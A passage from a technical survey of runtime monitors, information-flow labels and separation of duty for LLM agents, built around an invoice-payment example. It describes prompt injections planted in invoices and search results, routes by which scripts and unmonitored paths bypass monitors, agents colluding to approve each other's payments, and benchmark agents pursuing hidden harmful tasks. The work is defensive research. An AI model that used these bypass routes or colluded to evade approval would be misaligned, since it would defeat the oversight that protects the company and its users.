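4. The second model writes an email from `due`, and Prep proposes to send the result.

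FLOW allows this email, because no confidential value went into it. If the second model had taken the date from `bank`, the email would have been confidential and the monitor would have blocked it. Costa and colleagues call the second model "quarantined". It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the invoice cannot make it call one. FIDES can also force the model's output into a fixed format.

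For an email to the vendor in a session where Prep has already read the bank file, the verdicts compare like this:

| Who writes the email, and where the date comes from | FLOW on the full facts | Session label | Event graph | Labelled values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prep, from the bank file | Block | Block | Block | Block |
| Prep, from the invoice | Allow | Block | Block | Allow |
| Desk, from the invoice, with no input from Prep | Allow | Block | Allow | Allow |

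*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which also tracks values. According to Palumbo and colleagues, CaMeL separates control from data by making a plan before executing it. Text in the invoice can therefore change a value the plan uses, such as an amount, but not the plan itself. An interpreter runs the plan and records which values each new value depends on. Before a tool call, CaMeL applies its policy to every value the arguments depend on, directly or indirectly.

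Hiding data from the planner makes an agent less flexible because some tasks require the planner to read what it has fetched. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of calls and one final answer solve it whatever the data contain, as with forwarding a document. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is data-dependent because the planner cannot choose its next call without information from the list. It can query the quarantined model for a short answer in a fixed format, or read the variable directly and accept the more restrictive label.

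FIDES with suitable policies stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo. With policy enforcement, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when using GPT-4o, and 16% more when using OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. Variables let the agent continue with work that the policy would otherwise have blocked. With enforcement turned off, the extra complexity reduced task completion by 6.3% compared with the basic planner. Every planner tested, including FIDES, allowed practical attacks without policy checks, so hiding data was not enough protection by itself.

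These results also help explain the 33.2% in FORGE's comparison. Palumbo and colleagues ran FIDES's policy on AgentDojo's standard agent, apparently without FIDES's variables, so the model read everything. The low figure is therefore weak evidence of how many tasks the complete FIDES system would finish.

### Lowering a label

Joining labels never makes them less restrictive, since ℓ ⊑ ℓ ⊔ ℓ′ for any ℓ′. After a day of varied work, an agent's context is likely to carry the strictest label of anything it has read. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls this label creep and warns that it can make agents unusable unless someone devises safe rules for relaxing labels.

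The agent cannot be allowed to relax data-flow restrictions itself. If a summary of a confidential file counted as public, an attacker could leak the file's contents by planting an instruction to summarise it in full. Lowering a secrecy label, called declassification, therefore needs a decision by someone or something with authority over the data, as does raising the trustworthiness of data, called endorsement.

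In the invoice run, the vendor has a good reason to know when the money will arrive. The head of accounts could approve a standing exception to FLOW that lets only the payment date from the bank file go to the vendor that the company is paying. A monitor that labels individual values can apply the exception to the date alone. If a monitor has only one label for the whole session, lowering it to release the date would also release the account numbers in Prep's context. The monitor could instead allow just this email, but it would then need another way to check that the email contains only the date.

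FIDES can use a value's type to decide whether to relax its label. A yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model cannot contain an instruction such as "pay this account instead", so a policy can reasonably endorse it. Types are a weaker basis for declassification. A weekday carries less than three bits of information, but it is the information FLOW protects in the invoice run. An agent that may ask a hundred yes-or-no questions about a file can also learn up to a hundred bits of it.

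Palumbo and colleagues show a case where a person makes the decision. They divided OpenClaw, a personal assistant that serves people through several messaging channels, into four agents with separate memories. An outside client then asked about an unreleased product. FORGE blocked the answer unless the event graph contained a path from a vice president's approval to the proposed answer. Rephrasing the answer couldn't get around the rule, because the rule depended on the approval, not the wording.

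Another rule was meant to release part of a confidential record automatically. A manager's agent asked when a colleague was free, and the first draft of the answer mentioned medical appointments and stress about a client. A language model checked the draft and rejected it. The answering agent then had to rewrite it without access to the original records, so it could remove details but not look up new ones. The second draft gave only the free and busy times. This method is convenient, but the check can miss a cleverly worded detail, and each miss discloses something private, so it suits calendars better than bank files.

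An approval to release data also has to come from a trusted system, since anyone can write that a release is approved. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deny Without Disabling* by independently varying the real policy and the claims of authority in the agents' messages. The real policy strongly affected which actions ran, while the false claims changed how often they ran by less than ten percentage points. In the invoice run, a line on the invoice stating that the accounts department has cleared the payment date for release should not change any label.

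### Secrets assembled from harmless pieces

Labels can also be too permissive when each piece of a secret looks harmless. Suppose Prep, Check and Desk each hold a third of an account number, and the company has labelled each third "public" because nobody can use it alone. Another agent joins the pieces and proposes to send the full number to an outsider. The join of three public labels is still public, so a monitor that checks only the lattice would allow the message.

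Zhang and colleagues studied this problem using records divided among several agents. In one comparison, they changed only what the reviewer could read, keeping the pieces, the policy and the proposed action the same. A reviewer that checked each message separately allowed 413 of 480 forbidden actions, while one that combined the messages before checking allowed none. Both allowed 459 of 480 actions that the task required and the policy permitted, so the improvement did not come from blocking everything sensitive.

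The researchers constructed these cases so that each piece would pass the separate check, so the figure of 413 shows how badly such a check can fail, not how often agents assemble secrets in ordinary work. In another test, models wrote the messages themselves from pieces they were given. The forbidden record reappeared in only 3 of 60 cases, and the combined check blocked all three.

The combined check compares the pieces with a description of the protected record, so it can distinguish two records of the same kind, such as an access code that may go to the person who asked for it and another customer's code that may not. A filter that recognises access codes in general will either release both or withhold both. In the tests, such a filter usually withheld the forbidden code but never also released the permitted one. Identifying the particular record and enforcing the decision outside the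 model produced the correct result for both codes about 99% of the time.

The reviewer also needs information on which pieces belong together. When the researchers spread a record across as many agents as the team had room for, the review failed to identify the record in 19 of 168 runs. Every piece was present in those runs, but the links between them were missing or unusable. The monitor let actions involving an unidentified record go ahead because it had no specific reason to block them. Blocking all such actions would be safer but would also stop permitted ones.

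Software, rather than the models, should record those links. Given precise instructions, the models recorded the origins of their data almost perfectly, but in 676 of 840 runs at least one agent misreported what a message claimed about permission or how much authority the claim had. When software recorded the links and a separate model with access to the trusted policy made the permission decision, all four models tested in that role chose the right action in all 480 runs.

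An event graph could help here because it already holds the links between agents. For the account number, a Datalog rule could block an outside email that depends on all three pieces, even if each one is public. Someone would first have to list which pieces of each record become sensitive in combination, and nobody can list every combination. Labelling each piece "confidential" from the start avoids the list, but then the agents can't use pieces that are harmless alone.

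### Choices that copy no text

A monitor that follows only copied values misses influence on an agent's choices, as when the bank file determines which of two public form letters Prep sends. An attacker can exploit the same gap to control an agent. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that searches the web and then normally runs some code. An attacker plants a false claim in a search result that a new compliance procedure requires submitting all results to an outside website first, so the agent's next call submits them there. The search result influenced which tool the agent chose, and comparing that result with the text the agent sent may not reveal this.

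The NeuroTaint system analyses the record of a run after the run has ended. It first looks for text that the agent copied or paraphrased. If it finds none, it removes or replaces the suspect source and checks whether the agent would still have made the call. If the agent would not have called the outside website without the poisoned search result, the result probably caused the call. This is a small-scale version of the comparison that noninterference requires across all possible runs.

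Replacing the file once can provide evidence that it influenced the letter, but cannot rule out influence. If Prep sends letter A for both the real bank file and a neutral one, a third file might still have led to letter B. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so a different letter does not necessarily mean that the file caused the change.

NeuroTaint also keeps labels when an agent saves data for later, so Prep's stored note about the bank file would still count as confidential in a new session.

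Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios based on 20 agent frameworks. It found 93.5% of the flows from untrusted sources to sensitive calls, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. On a measure that combines the two rates, it scored 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a checker modelled on FIDES that used only labels and known paths between tools. The researchers built the scenarios around the kinds of flow NeuroTaint looks for, which probably favours it. Wang and colleagues' survey lists both NeuroTaint and FIDES among works that had not yet passed peer review.

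An offline audit can show that a choice leaked something, but only after the letter has been sent. A monitor can prevent the leak by using coarser labels. A session label or an event graph blocks both form letters once Prep's model has read the bank file, because neither tracks how the model used it. A monitor that labels values can also block them if it treats Prep's choice as data. When Prep uses information from the bank file to choose a letter, the choice becomes confidential, and so does the letter. The company then has to declassify the choice or not send the email.

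## Effects and actions that the tool-call record misses

A monitor can carry a label from one event to the next only if its record contains both events. An agent with a shell can do many things that the record doesn't show. Suppose Prep, in the invoice run, is allowed to run shell commands and proposes `python3 summary.py`. The record lists the tool as "shell" and the command as its only argument. If the script opens the vendor bank file and sends its contents to an outside address, the run breaks FLOW, but the record shows neither a read of the bank file nor an outside message.

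An action can also take effect without passing the monitor at all. In that case the record doesn't even contain a call.

### One command, different effects

In an example of hidden effects from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks a coding agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. What this command deletes depends on the Makefile, a file of build instructions in the workspace. In one workspace it deletes only the build directory, and in another it deletes the source code and the project's version history.

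The command is the same in both cases, and the earlier tool calls can be too. To tell the cases apart, the monitor needs information about what the command would do in this workspace.

The recorded text can also differ from what runs. A command passes through several layers of software between the agent and the program, and any of them may change it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) compares the structure that each layer received with the one the agent sent. A benchmark that recorded only the first layer, a wrapper around the command, detected none of the 48 errors that arose at a later layer.

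### Turning calls into typed events

Part of the problem is only a matter of form. An agent can read the same file through a shell command, a dedicated tool or one field of a larger request. A rule that looks for one of these forms misses the others. VIGIL, a monitor by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, converts all of them into the same typed event, which has four parts: an action, a set of named arguments, a status and a shortened output. For the bank file, the conversion could look like this:

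```
shell:       cat bank.csv
file tool:   read_file(path="bank.csv")
batch tool:  run(steps=[{op: "read", file: "bank.csv"}])

typed event: action = read, file = bank.csv,
             status = success, output = "8820 ..."
```

To recover the arguments, VIGIL uses a catalogue of common commands and analyses the code of scripts that come with the agent's skills. A skill is a package of instructions, scripts and tools that an agent can load, and its documentation often contains rules. One rule in the tests concerned software that finds moving objects in a car's video. It required the agent to validate certain intermediate results before using them:

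for every event *e* that uses a result *x*, some earlier event *e*′ validated the same *x*.

In one recorded run, the agent estimated the camera's motion and used the estimate without validating it. It validated only the final output, which passed. Each call was acceptable on its own, so the monitor found the violation only by comparing the arguments of several events.

VIGIL uses a language model to translate the documentation into formal rules, and a logic solver to check the events against those rules. If the events contradict a rule, the solver identifies the event responsible. The translation took about 4 seconds per run on average, and the check took 0.27 seconds.

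The main test used 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule. VIGIL caught 69 of these and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 80. A language model that read each run in full caught 48 and wrongly flagged 5. Without the step that recovers arguments, VIGIL's detection rate fell from 95.8% to 63.9%, so most of its advantage depends on having the arguments in a usable form.

The figures probably overstate how well VIGIL would detect violations in general, because Li, Chen and colleagues kept a violating run only if they could identify the responsible events in the record. This favours violations that a record can show. In one violation that VIGIL missed, a script created an archive and then deleted the original file without the required integrity check in between. Both steps happened inside the script, so the record contained no event for either.

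VIGIL treats its record as complete, so it takes a record with no network call as proof that the run made none. This lets it verify that something never happened, but the conclusion is wrong if a script made a network call that the record missed.

### Running the command before judging it

Tether, the monitor by Sistla and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities, observes what a command does instead of inferring it from the text. It handles each command in five steps:

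1. Run the command on a temporary layer over the file system, so that changes go to a scratch directory instead of the real files.
2. Trace its system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, start a program or send data. The trace includes programs that the command starts. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request and records its destination.
3. Infer abstract actions from the trace. Tether has 11 kinds, including read, write, copy, delete and upload.
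4. Check each action against the policy, using a label for every file and another for the agent's context, and update the labels.
5. If the policy permits the actions, keep the file changes and forward the held requests. Otherwise, discard them.

The third step is the hardest, because one process may issue thousands of system calls and none of them is labelled as a copy. Tether tracks which files each process has read. When a process writes a file, Tether infers a write if the process had read no files, a copy if it had read one, and a combination if it had read several. If the process prints something, Tether treats the agent as having read all those files, because printed output goes into the prompt. If the process sends data to the network, Tether treats each of those files as uploaded.

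In the paper's main example, an agent may upload status reports to an outside site but must not send it a sensitive inventory. The relevant rule is:

allow upload(*file*, *site*) only if label(*file*) ⊑ public.

The agent runs three commands, and the first and third are identical.

| Command | Inferred action | Label of the report afterwards | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upload the report | upload(report, site) | Public | Allow |
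| Copy the inventory over the report | copy(inventory, report) | Sensitive | Allow |
| Upload the report | upload(report, site) | Sensitive | Deny |

Copying the inventory into the report is harmless by itself because both files stay on the machine, but it changes the report's label. The label of the agent's context stays the same because the inventory's contents never entered the prompt, so the agent can still upload other public files.

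If the agent copies the inventory through a temporary file first, the label follows each copy and the same rule blocks the upload. A rule in Dogwood, the AWS language for conditions on earlier calls, has to list each chain of copies. Sistla and colleagues calculate that if an agent has *m* ways to copy a file, covering every chain of up to *k* copies takes *m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ patterns. Three ways and up to three copies take 39 patterns, and a chain of four copies matches none of them. A simpler Dogwood rule can block the upload of any file written after someone read the inventory, but it also blocks uploads of public templates copied after that read.

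Tether would handle Prep's `summary.py` in the same way. The trace would show that the script opened the bank file, and the proxy would hold the message until the monitor had checked it.

Network requests limit how much Tether can undo. The proxy forwards a request once the policy permits everything up to that point, and the command may then continue with the reply. If a later action in the same command breaks the policy, Tether can discard the file changes but can't recall the request.

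### Why a search counts as reading secrets

If an agent searches the whole disk for the word "timeout", the search program must read every file, including any that contain passwords. It may print only two lines from a public file, but the system calls show which files the program read, not which ones the printed lines came from. So Tether assumes that the agent has read the secrets and blocks further actions.

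The opposite assumption would be unsafe, because a program that reads a password and prints it in disguised form could make much the same system calls. Sistla and colleagues regard such false denials as a basic limit of monitoring system calls. An administrator can reduce them by keeping secrets out of the directories the agent may search.

### Results on recorded runs

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded runs from two collections of coding and system-administration tasks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In the harmful runs, the agent had a hidden task in addition to its ordinary one. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which a language model reviews proposed commands.

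| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked, of 344 | Benign runs wrongly blocked, of 1,590 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default setting | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy in its instructions | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

When given the written policy, the model blocked fewer benign runs than Tether but missed more harmful ones. It did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts in either setting. Its verdicts on the same run could also vary between attempts.

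Auto Mode's higher rate of false denials in its default setting comes mostly from MonitoringBenchHonest, where it wrongly blocked 77 of 218 benign runs, compared with Tether's 5. On LinuxArena the two were close, with Auto Mode wrongly blocking 78 of 1,372 and Tether 69.

Of Tether's 74 false denials, 17 came from reads of secret or sensitive files, such as searches of the whole disk, 50 from changes to protected system files that were not requested in the task, and 7 from contact with outside hosts that were not declared in the task. Sistla and colleagues consider the denials in the last two groups reasonable, and a deployed system could ask the user about these actions instead of denying them.

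The perfect detection rate calls for more caution because the test counted only runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. The researchers also refined the policy by testing successive versions on benchmark runs, so the results partly reflect how well they fitted the policy to those runs. A test on new tasks with a fixed policy would be more informative.

Among the remaining replayable runs, 28.2% in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena required judging content. For example, an agent with permission to edit a program may add a malicious line, using the same system calls as a legitimate edit. Many other runs used databases or background processes, whose effects Tether doesn't yet model. Blocking those channels would let it intercept another 36.3% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% in LinuxArena, but an agent that needs a database couldn't then do its job.

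Tether's policy has machine-checked proofs, including one that no sequence of permitted actions sends secret data off the local machine. The proofs concern abstract actions, so they assume that Tether infers those actions correctly from system calls. To test this assumption, the researchers generated file operations with known data flows, ran them through many system mechanisms and compared the resulting labels and decisions with the correct ones. They also had a model try to defeat the monitor on ten tasks. The model's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of the monitor as the researchers repaired gaps in the tracing. These results support the assumption, but Tether could still infer the wrong action from a mechanism that neither test covered.

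### Showing the effects to a model

Some harmful edits look like legitimate ones at the level of system calls, so a monitor may need a judgement about the user's request as well. Caper, the system by Wu and colleagues, also runs each command in a sandbox first, but a language model makes the decision. The model receives the task, the history, the command and a report of at most 8 kilobytes on what the command did. The report lists changed files, attempted connections, output and reads of protected data, along with the files each process had read beforehand. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

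One test of Caper isolates the value of this report with 102 tasks in which an ordinary command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of the safe twins, so it did not get this result by blocking everything.

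On a second benchmark, built by other researchers, the rate of harm was 6.7% with Caper and at least 14.8% with the alternatives. Caper still allows some harm, and its model's verdicts are less predictable than Tether's, which follow fixed rules. A company could use both, with fixed rules for the bank file and a model to judge whether an edit fits the request.

Caper switches off outside network access while it tests a command, so a command that needs a live reply may fail.

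### Actions that no monitor checks

All these systems depend on the command reaching them. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) assumes that the command will reach them in deployments where the agent can run code, so someone has to test that assumption.

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, provide such a test. They list 15 paths from an agent's decision to an effect, such as a call to a tool server, a new process or a direct network connection. For each path and each of eight arrangements of controls, they work out which of three outcomes to expect:

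- Checked: the action passes a point where the control evaluates it.
- Bypassed: the action takes effect without passing such a point.
- Prevented: something other than the policy blocks the path, such as a network filter.

The table shows how many paths four of these arrangements should always check. Some further paths depend on how an engineer connects the parts.

| Position of the control | Paths always checked, of 15 | Information available |
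| --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP | 1 | Contents of the request |
| Gateway for all tool servers | 3 | Contents of the request |
| Harness | 5 | Tool, arguments and session |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | Files, network addresses and processes, but no tool or session |

Five paths bypass every monitoring arrangement outside the kernel, including operations that the harness's own code performs directly, work it hands to a scheduler, and processes that continue after the tool call ends. Combining a gateway with checks in the harness gives the monitor more information about the calls it receives, but doesn't cover these paths.

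To measure real controls, guardscope runs 15 fixed actions through an agent harness without a language model, so every run is the same. It compares the control's log with a separate record from the kernel. An action that appears only in the kernel's record has bypassed the control. Before each run, guardscope also sends one action that the policy must refuse, to check that the control is working.

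With a gateway and harness checks combined, all seven tool calls passed a check. The other eight actions, which included writing files, starting processes, reading credentials and connecting to the network, took effect in every run without any check. An auditor reading only the control's log would have seen every tool call but no sign of the other eight actions.

Toyoda and colleagues also measured *ActPlane*, which enforces rules in the kernel. For example, it can require tests to pass before an agent commits a change to a code repository, even if a script makes the commit. In ActPlane's own evaluation, it slowed agent workloads by 1.9%. In the guardscope run, it checked seven of the 15 actions and blocked one. It missed the seven tool calls and one network message because this version did not monitor the relevant operations. Enforcement in the kernel would have allowed wider coverage.

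Together, the two sets of checks should cover 14 of the 15 actions, although the researchers didn't test that combination. A company using both would also have to match the two records, because the kernel's events don't show which tool call caused them. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026) likewise recommends kernel controls as a backstop to checks that have more context.

The measurements cover only four of the 15 paths, and the expected outcomes for the other 11 come from analysing the designs. Toyoda and colleagues also stress that "checked" means only that the control evaluated the action, so a badly written policy may still allow an action it should block.

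The results suggest testing each route to the payment system in the invoice run, including routes that Prep has no reason to use. If a script can reach the payment system directly with Prep's credentials, it can release P17 without involving APPROVAL. A network filter that permits payment traffic only from the gateway would prevent this. Comparing the payment system's own records with the monitor's log would reveal a route that the filter missed, but only after the payment had been made.

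## Separation of duty among agents and people

Even when every action passes through the monitor, the monitor must still identify who is behind each one. Separation of duty is the rule that no single principal may carry out all the steps of a sensitive operation. DUTY applies this rule to payments by preventing the person behind a payment's creation from also being behind its approval. A clerk who can both create and approve payments can invent a vendor and keep the money. If the two steps require two people, the clerk needs an accomplice, who may refuse or reveal the fraud.

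Accountants relied on this rule long before computers. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) made it a principle of computer security for businesses. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) says that Clark and Wilson gave each step of a process to a different person. They also suggested choosing those people at random, so that conspirators couldn't count on handling the same payment. But a security administrator had to keep the duties apart by hand when granting permissions.

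Sandhu (1988), in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*, proposed attaching to each object an expression that limits which steps people may carry out on it. As people act, the expression turns into a history. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, gives the example of a voucher for a cheque:

```
At the start              After two steps
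prepare:  a clerk         prepare:  Tom
approve:  a supervisor    approve:  Dick
issue:    a clerk         issue:    a clerk
```

Each step needs a different person, so the system stops Tom from issuing this cheque even though he is a clerk. He may still issue cheques for vouchers that other clerks prepared.

The voucher's own record holds its history, so the check does not depend on where a session ends. If P17 carried its creator's name in the same way, DUTY would still work when the handover to Check opens a new session. Sandhu keeps a full history only for short-lived objects such as vouchers. An account may go through hundreds of debits and credits, so its record lists only a few people, such as the supervisor who created it. That is enough to stop the supervisor from approving cheques for the account. A similar rule for the invoice run would stop whoever last changed a vendor's account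 number from approving payments to that vendor.

### Static, dynamic and history-based separation

Simon and Zurko collected the forms that separation of duty had taken by 1997. The table shows how four of them would apply to Dana if the company wanted her to create some payments and approve others.

| Form | Rule | Dana approves Omar's payment | Dana approves her own payment | Dana corrects her own payment |
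| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static | Nobody may hold both roles | Block | Block | Allow |
| Simple dynamic | Nobody may use both roles at once | Allow after she switches roles | Allow after she switches roles | Allow |
| Object-based | Nobody may act twice on the same object | Allow | Block | Block |
| History-based | Nobody may perform all the steps of a task on the same object | Allow | Block | Allow |

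Static separation needs only a list of who holds which role, not a log. Simon and Zurko consider it too rigid for real organisations, where people often have good reasons to act in both roles. It can also fail when roles change. If Dana creates P17 on Monday and the company makes her an approver instead on Tuesday, a check of the current list lets her approve P17 because she never held both roles at once. Simple dynamic separation has a similar weakness, which Dana can exploit just by switching roles.

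History-based separation gives the intended answer in all three cases. Written over the log *L*, DUTY is:

for all completed events *e* and *e*′ in *L*: if *e* created a payment and *e*′ approved the same payment, then person(*e*) ≠ person(*e*′).

When an agent proposes to approve a payment, the monitor looks for the call that created it and blocks the approval if the same person is responsible for both. This check requires four facts from the log: the tool, the payment number, whether the creation succeeded, and the person responsible for each call. Simon and Zurko describe the required history as a table with one bit for each combination of principal, action and target, which generalises the table used in the Chinese Wall policy.

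If Omar creates a payment and Dana replaces the account number, Dana should count as a creator too, so the rule must cover every tool that changes a payment. If the company defines the task as creating, approving and releasing a payment, the history-based rule only stops one person from doing all three, so Dana could create and approve P17 as long as Omar released it. DUTY avoids this by treating creation and approval as a separate task.

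US government guidance leaves these choices to the organisation. Control AC-5 in NIST's catalogue requires an organisation to identify the duties that need separating and define access rights that support separating them. Its discussion adds that the people who administer access control should not also administer audit, so whoever can edit DUTY should not control the log that would reveal the edit. The fuller text in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* warns that violations can span several systems, such as when payments are created in one application and approved in another. The control's discussion refers to dividing functions among "different individuals or roles", so a company could argue that Prep and Check meet this wording because they have different roles, even if Dana directs both.

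### What counts as a different party

In step 6 of the invoice run, Check proposes to approve P17 with a token issued to Dana. Dana is also behind the payment's creation, so a monitor that compares the people behind the calls denies the approval, while one that compares only agent names allows it. Simon and Zurko anticipated the general problem and recommended a way to group all the principals that belong to one user, because a company has to divide duties between users, not just between principals.

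A name is only one of several things that could make two agents "different":

| What the monitor compares | In step 6 | What a difference protects against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent name | Prep and Check | Very little, since one person can start many agents |
| Credential | Possibly two tokens | Theft of a single token |
| Delegating person | Dana and Dana | Fraud by one person |
| Operator | The company runs both | Misuse by one operator |
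| Context | Separate, but Check has Prep's handover | A planted instruction that reached only one agent |
| Underlying model | Possibly the same | Errors that come from one model's training |

DUTY exists to prevent fraud, so the delegating person must differ, even if nothing else does. Requiring different operators would block every approval inside the company. Using different contexts and models can catch mistakes, but it doesn't prevent fraud when Dana delegates both duties.

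Separation of duty also depends on who controls an agent's instructions. If Check acts under Omar's token but Dana can edit its prompt, she could tell it to approve whatever Prep creates. Sandhu considered an early version of this problem, in which programs make decisions that people used to make. He wanted to keep the preparing, approving and issuing programs separate, with no programmer able to modify all three. For agents, the same restriction should cover prompts, tools and reference documents. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the documents that agents consult by barring the author of a version from approving it.

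Whether two instances of one model should count as separate parties depends on the kind of error the second is supposed to catch. A fresh instance may have a different task, no tools and none of the text that misled the first. If a planted sentence in the invoice caused Prep to raise the amount, a checker that receives only the purchase order and the payment has a good chance of noticing the discrepancy. But both instances have the same weights, so the second is likely to repeat an error that comes from training, such as trusting a message because it sounds official.

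Let *p* be the chance that the first instance misses a fault, and *q* the chance that the second misses it given that the first did. Both miss it with probability *p* × *q*. If each misses 5% of faults independently, the pair misses one fault in 400. If the second misses every fault the first misses, *q* is 100% and the pair still misses one in 20. A company can estimate *q* by giving both instances payments with known faults.

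A test in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen et al., 2026) suggests that *q* can be high when both instances read the same text. The test gave models false claims meant to justify a protected action such as a payment. With unsigned claims, Llama 4 Maverick chose the action in 98.3% of cases, so a second instance given the same message would presumably have agreed almost every time. Claude Sonnet 5 never chose it. That doesn't make Claude a good checker, because the text was identical when the claim was true, and a model that refuses everything would also score 0% on false claims.

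Two agent instances with separate contexts can be useful as two checks, but under DUTY they should count as one party whenever the same person controls both.

### Agents that approve for one another

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) cites an industry warning that agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests by sending them through one another. In the simplest case, one person starts two agents and each approves the other's payments. Comparing the person behind each request with the person behind its approval catches this.

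DUTY doesn't catch a second arrangement, in which Omar gives his own agent a token and lets it approve routine payments. Prep creates P17 and asks Omar's agent to approve it. The agent does so because Prep tells it that the amounts match. The log records Dana as the creator and Omar as the approver, so DUTY passes, although Omar has never looked at the payment. If Omar's agent also sends its own payments to Prep for approval under Dana's token, neither Dana nor Omar checks any of these payments.

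The monitor can't simply block approvals that the creator's agent asked for, because creators normally ask for approval. It needs evidence that Omar made the decision himself.

Giving the agents separate roles doesn't rule out collusion either. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) divides proposing and deciding between separate components, but assumes there is no collusion, which the separation requires. It also notes that an agent can get a wrong verdict from a reliable policy engine by falsifying the context it sends. For instance, if Prep can write the "on behalf of" field, it can put Omar's name there.

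### Qualified sets of signers

Zhu and colleagues address the routing problem by defining separately which agents can send messages to each other, whose signatures authorise an action, and which agents can ask a tool to carry it out. Passing on an approval does not give an agent the right to sign one.

For each action *x*, the policy lists the qualified sets of signers, *Q*ₓ. Let *S*(π) be the set of distinct signers whose authenticated signatures appear in a proof π. The tool accepts the proof if the signatures cover this action, are recent enough, and satisfy:

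some set *Q* in *Q*ₓ is contained in *S*(π).

Suppose the company requires two of three managers, Omar, Lena and Raj, to sign any payment above $10,000. The qualified sets are {Omar, Lena}, {Omar, Raj} and {Lena, Raj}.

| Signatures on P17 | Distinct signers | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omar signs twice | Omar | Reject |
| Omar and Prep sign | Omar, Prep | Reject |
| Omar and Lena sign | Omar, Lena | Accept |

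Relaying the request through more agents does not add anyone to a qualified set. Zhu and colleagues call the size of the smallest qualified set the authority cut. Here two managers must sign, so the authority cut is two, and an attacker has to compromise at least two managers to get a false approval accepted.

This guarantee assumes that each signer controls their own key and that honest signers don't endorse unsupported claims. If Prep can use both Omar's and Lena's keys, an attacker can break the guarantee by compromising Prep alone.

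In tests with invalid proofs, Nemotron 3 Super still requested the protected action in 52.1% of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%. The tool applies a fixed check, so it carried out none of these requests. The models requested the action too often for the check to be left to them. In a test of one model, a false claim passed when compromised signers supplied a valid proof. Two signatures on P17 show that two managers approved it, but the vendor may never have delivered the goods.

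### Measuring how many parties an action needs

A written policy may require two parties for an action that the system lets one party complete alone. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures the separation that a system actually imposes. For each outcome that the system can produce, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, it finds every group of principals that can bring the outcome about but could not if any one member were removed. It then averages the size of the smallest such group over all outcomes.

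They applied this to 599 outcomes and 13 configurations of three coding agents: Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI.

| Configuration | Possible outcomes, of 599 | Average number of principals needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, asking the user for approval | 597 | 1.467 |
| Codex, with a model as approver | 597 | 1.467 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, building or planning | 537 | 1.000 |
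| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 1.857 |
| Gemini CLI, default with model review | 552 | 2.837 |

For Codex with approvals, the main agent can bring about 318 outcomes alone and needs a reviewer for the other 279, so the average number of parties needed per outcome is (318 + 2 × 279) / 597 = 1.467. Full access adds only two outcomes, but the agent can bring about all 599 alone. OpenCode's planning mode restricts the ordinary file-editing tool, but the agent can still change files through the shell, so its figures are the same as those for the building mode. Gemini's planning mode removes the shell and leaves 76 outcomes.

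Adding agents doesn't necessarily add separation. An agent that Codex starts as a helper inherits the main agent's permissions, so it becomes another party that can act alone. Chen and colleagues call this replication. A reviewer increases separation only where the action can't happen without the reviewer. A model that serves as Codex's approver checks the main agent, but it can also bring about 134 of the outcomes by itself.

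The averages give deleting a build file the same weight as reading a password. If Chen and colleagues missed a route, an outcome could need fewer parties than they found. They also count every reviewer as a separate principal, however careless or dependent. For P17, if only Prep and Check can get the payment created and approved, the measure gives two parties even though the same person is behind both.

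### Separating writing from running

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) builds separation of duty into the software that runs the agents. A party that can write something with an effect may not also authorise that effect. Each agent has a grant, a list of what it may do. An agent can pass part of its grant to agents it starts but cannot extend its own, and a machine-checked proof covers this restriction.

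The main example is separating writing code from running it. One agent, the builder, may edit and compile the source but not run the result. A parent agent hands the compiled program to a second agent, the runner, which may run it but can't change it. If a planted instruction makes the builder write harmful code, the code doesn't run until the parent hands it over. If the instruction reaches the runner, the runner can act only on that program and can't alter it. Compiling can execute code, so the builder also needs a sandbox without network access.

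L3M can separate reading private data from sending data out in a similar way. One agent reads the private files without network access, and another searches the web without access to the files. If the first agent may send the second only one message of *k* bytes, and no other channel connects them, at most 8*k* bits of the private data can get out. The limit has to be tight to protect a bank file, because an eight-digit account number takes only about 27 bits and even a ten-byte message can carry 80.

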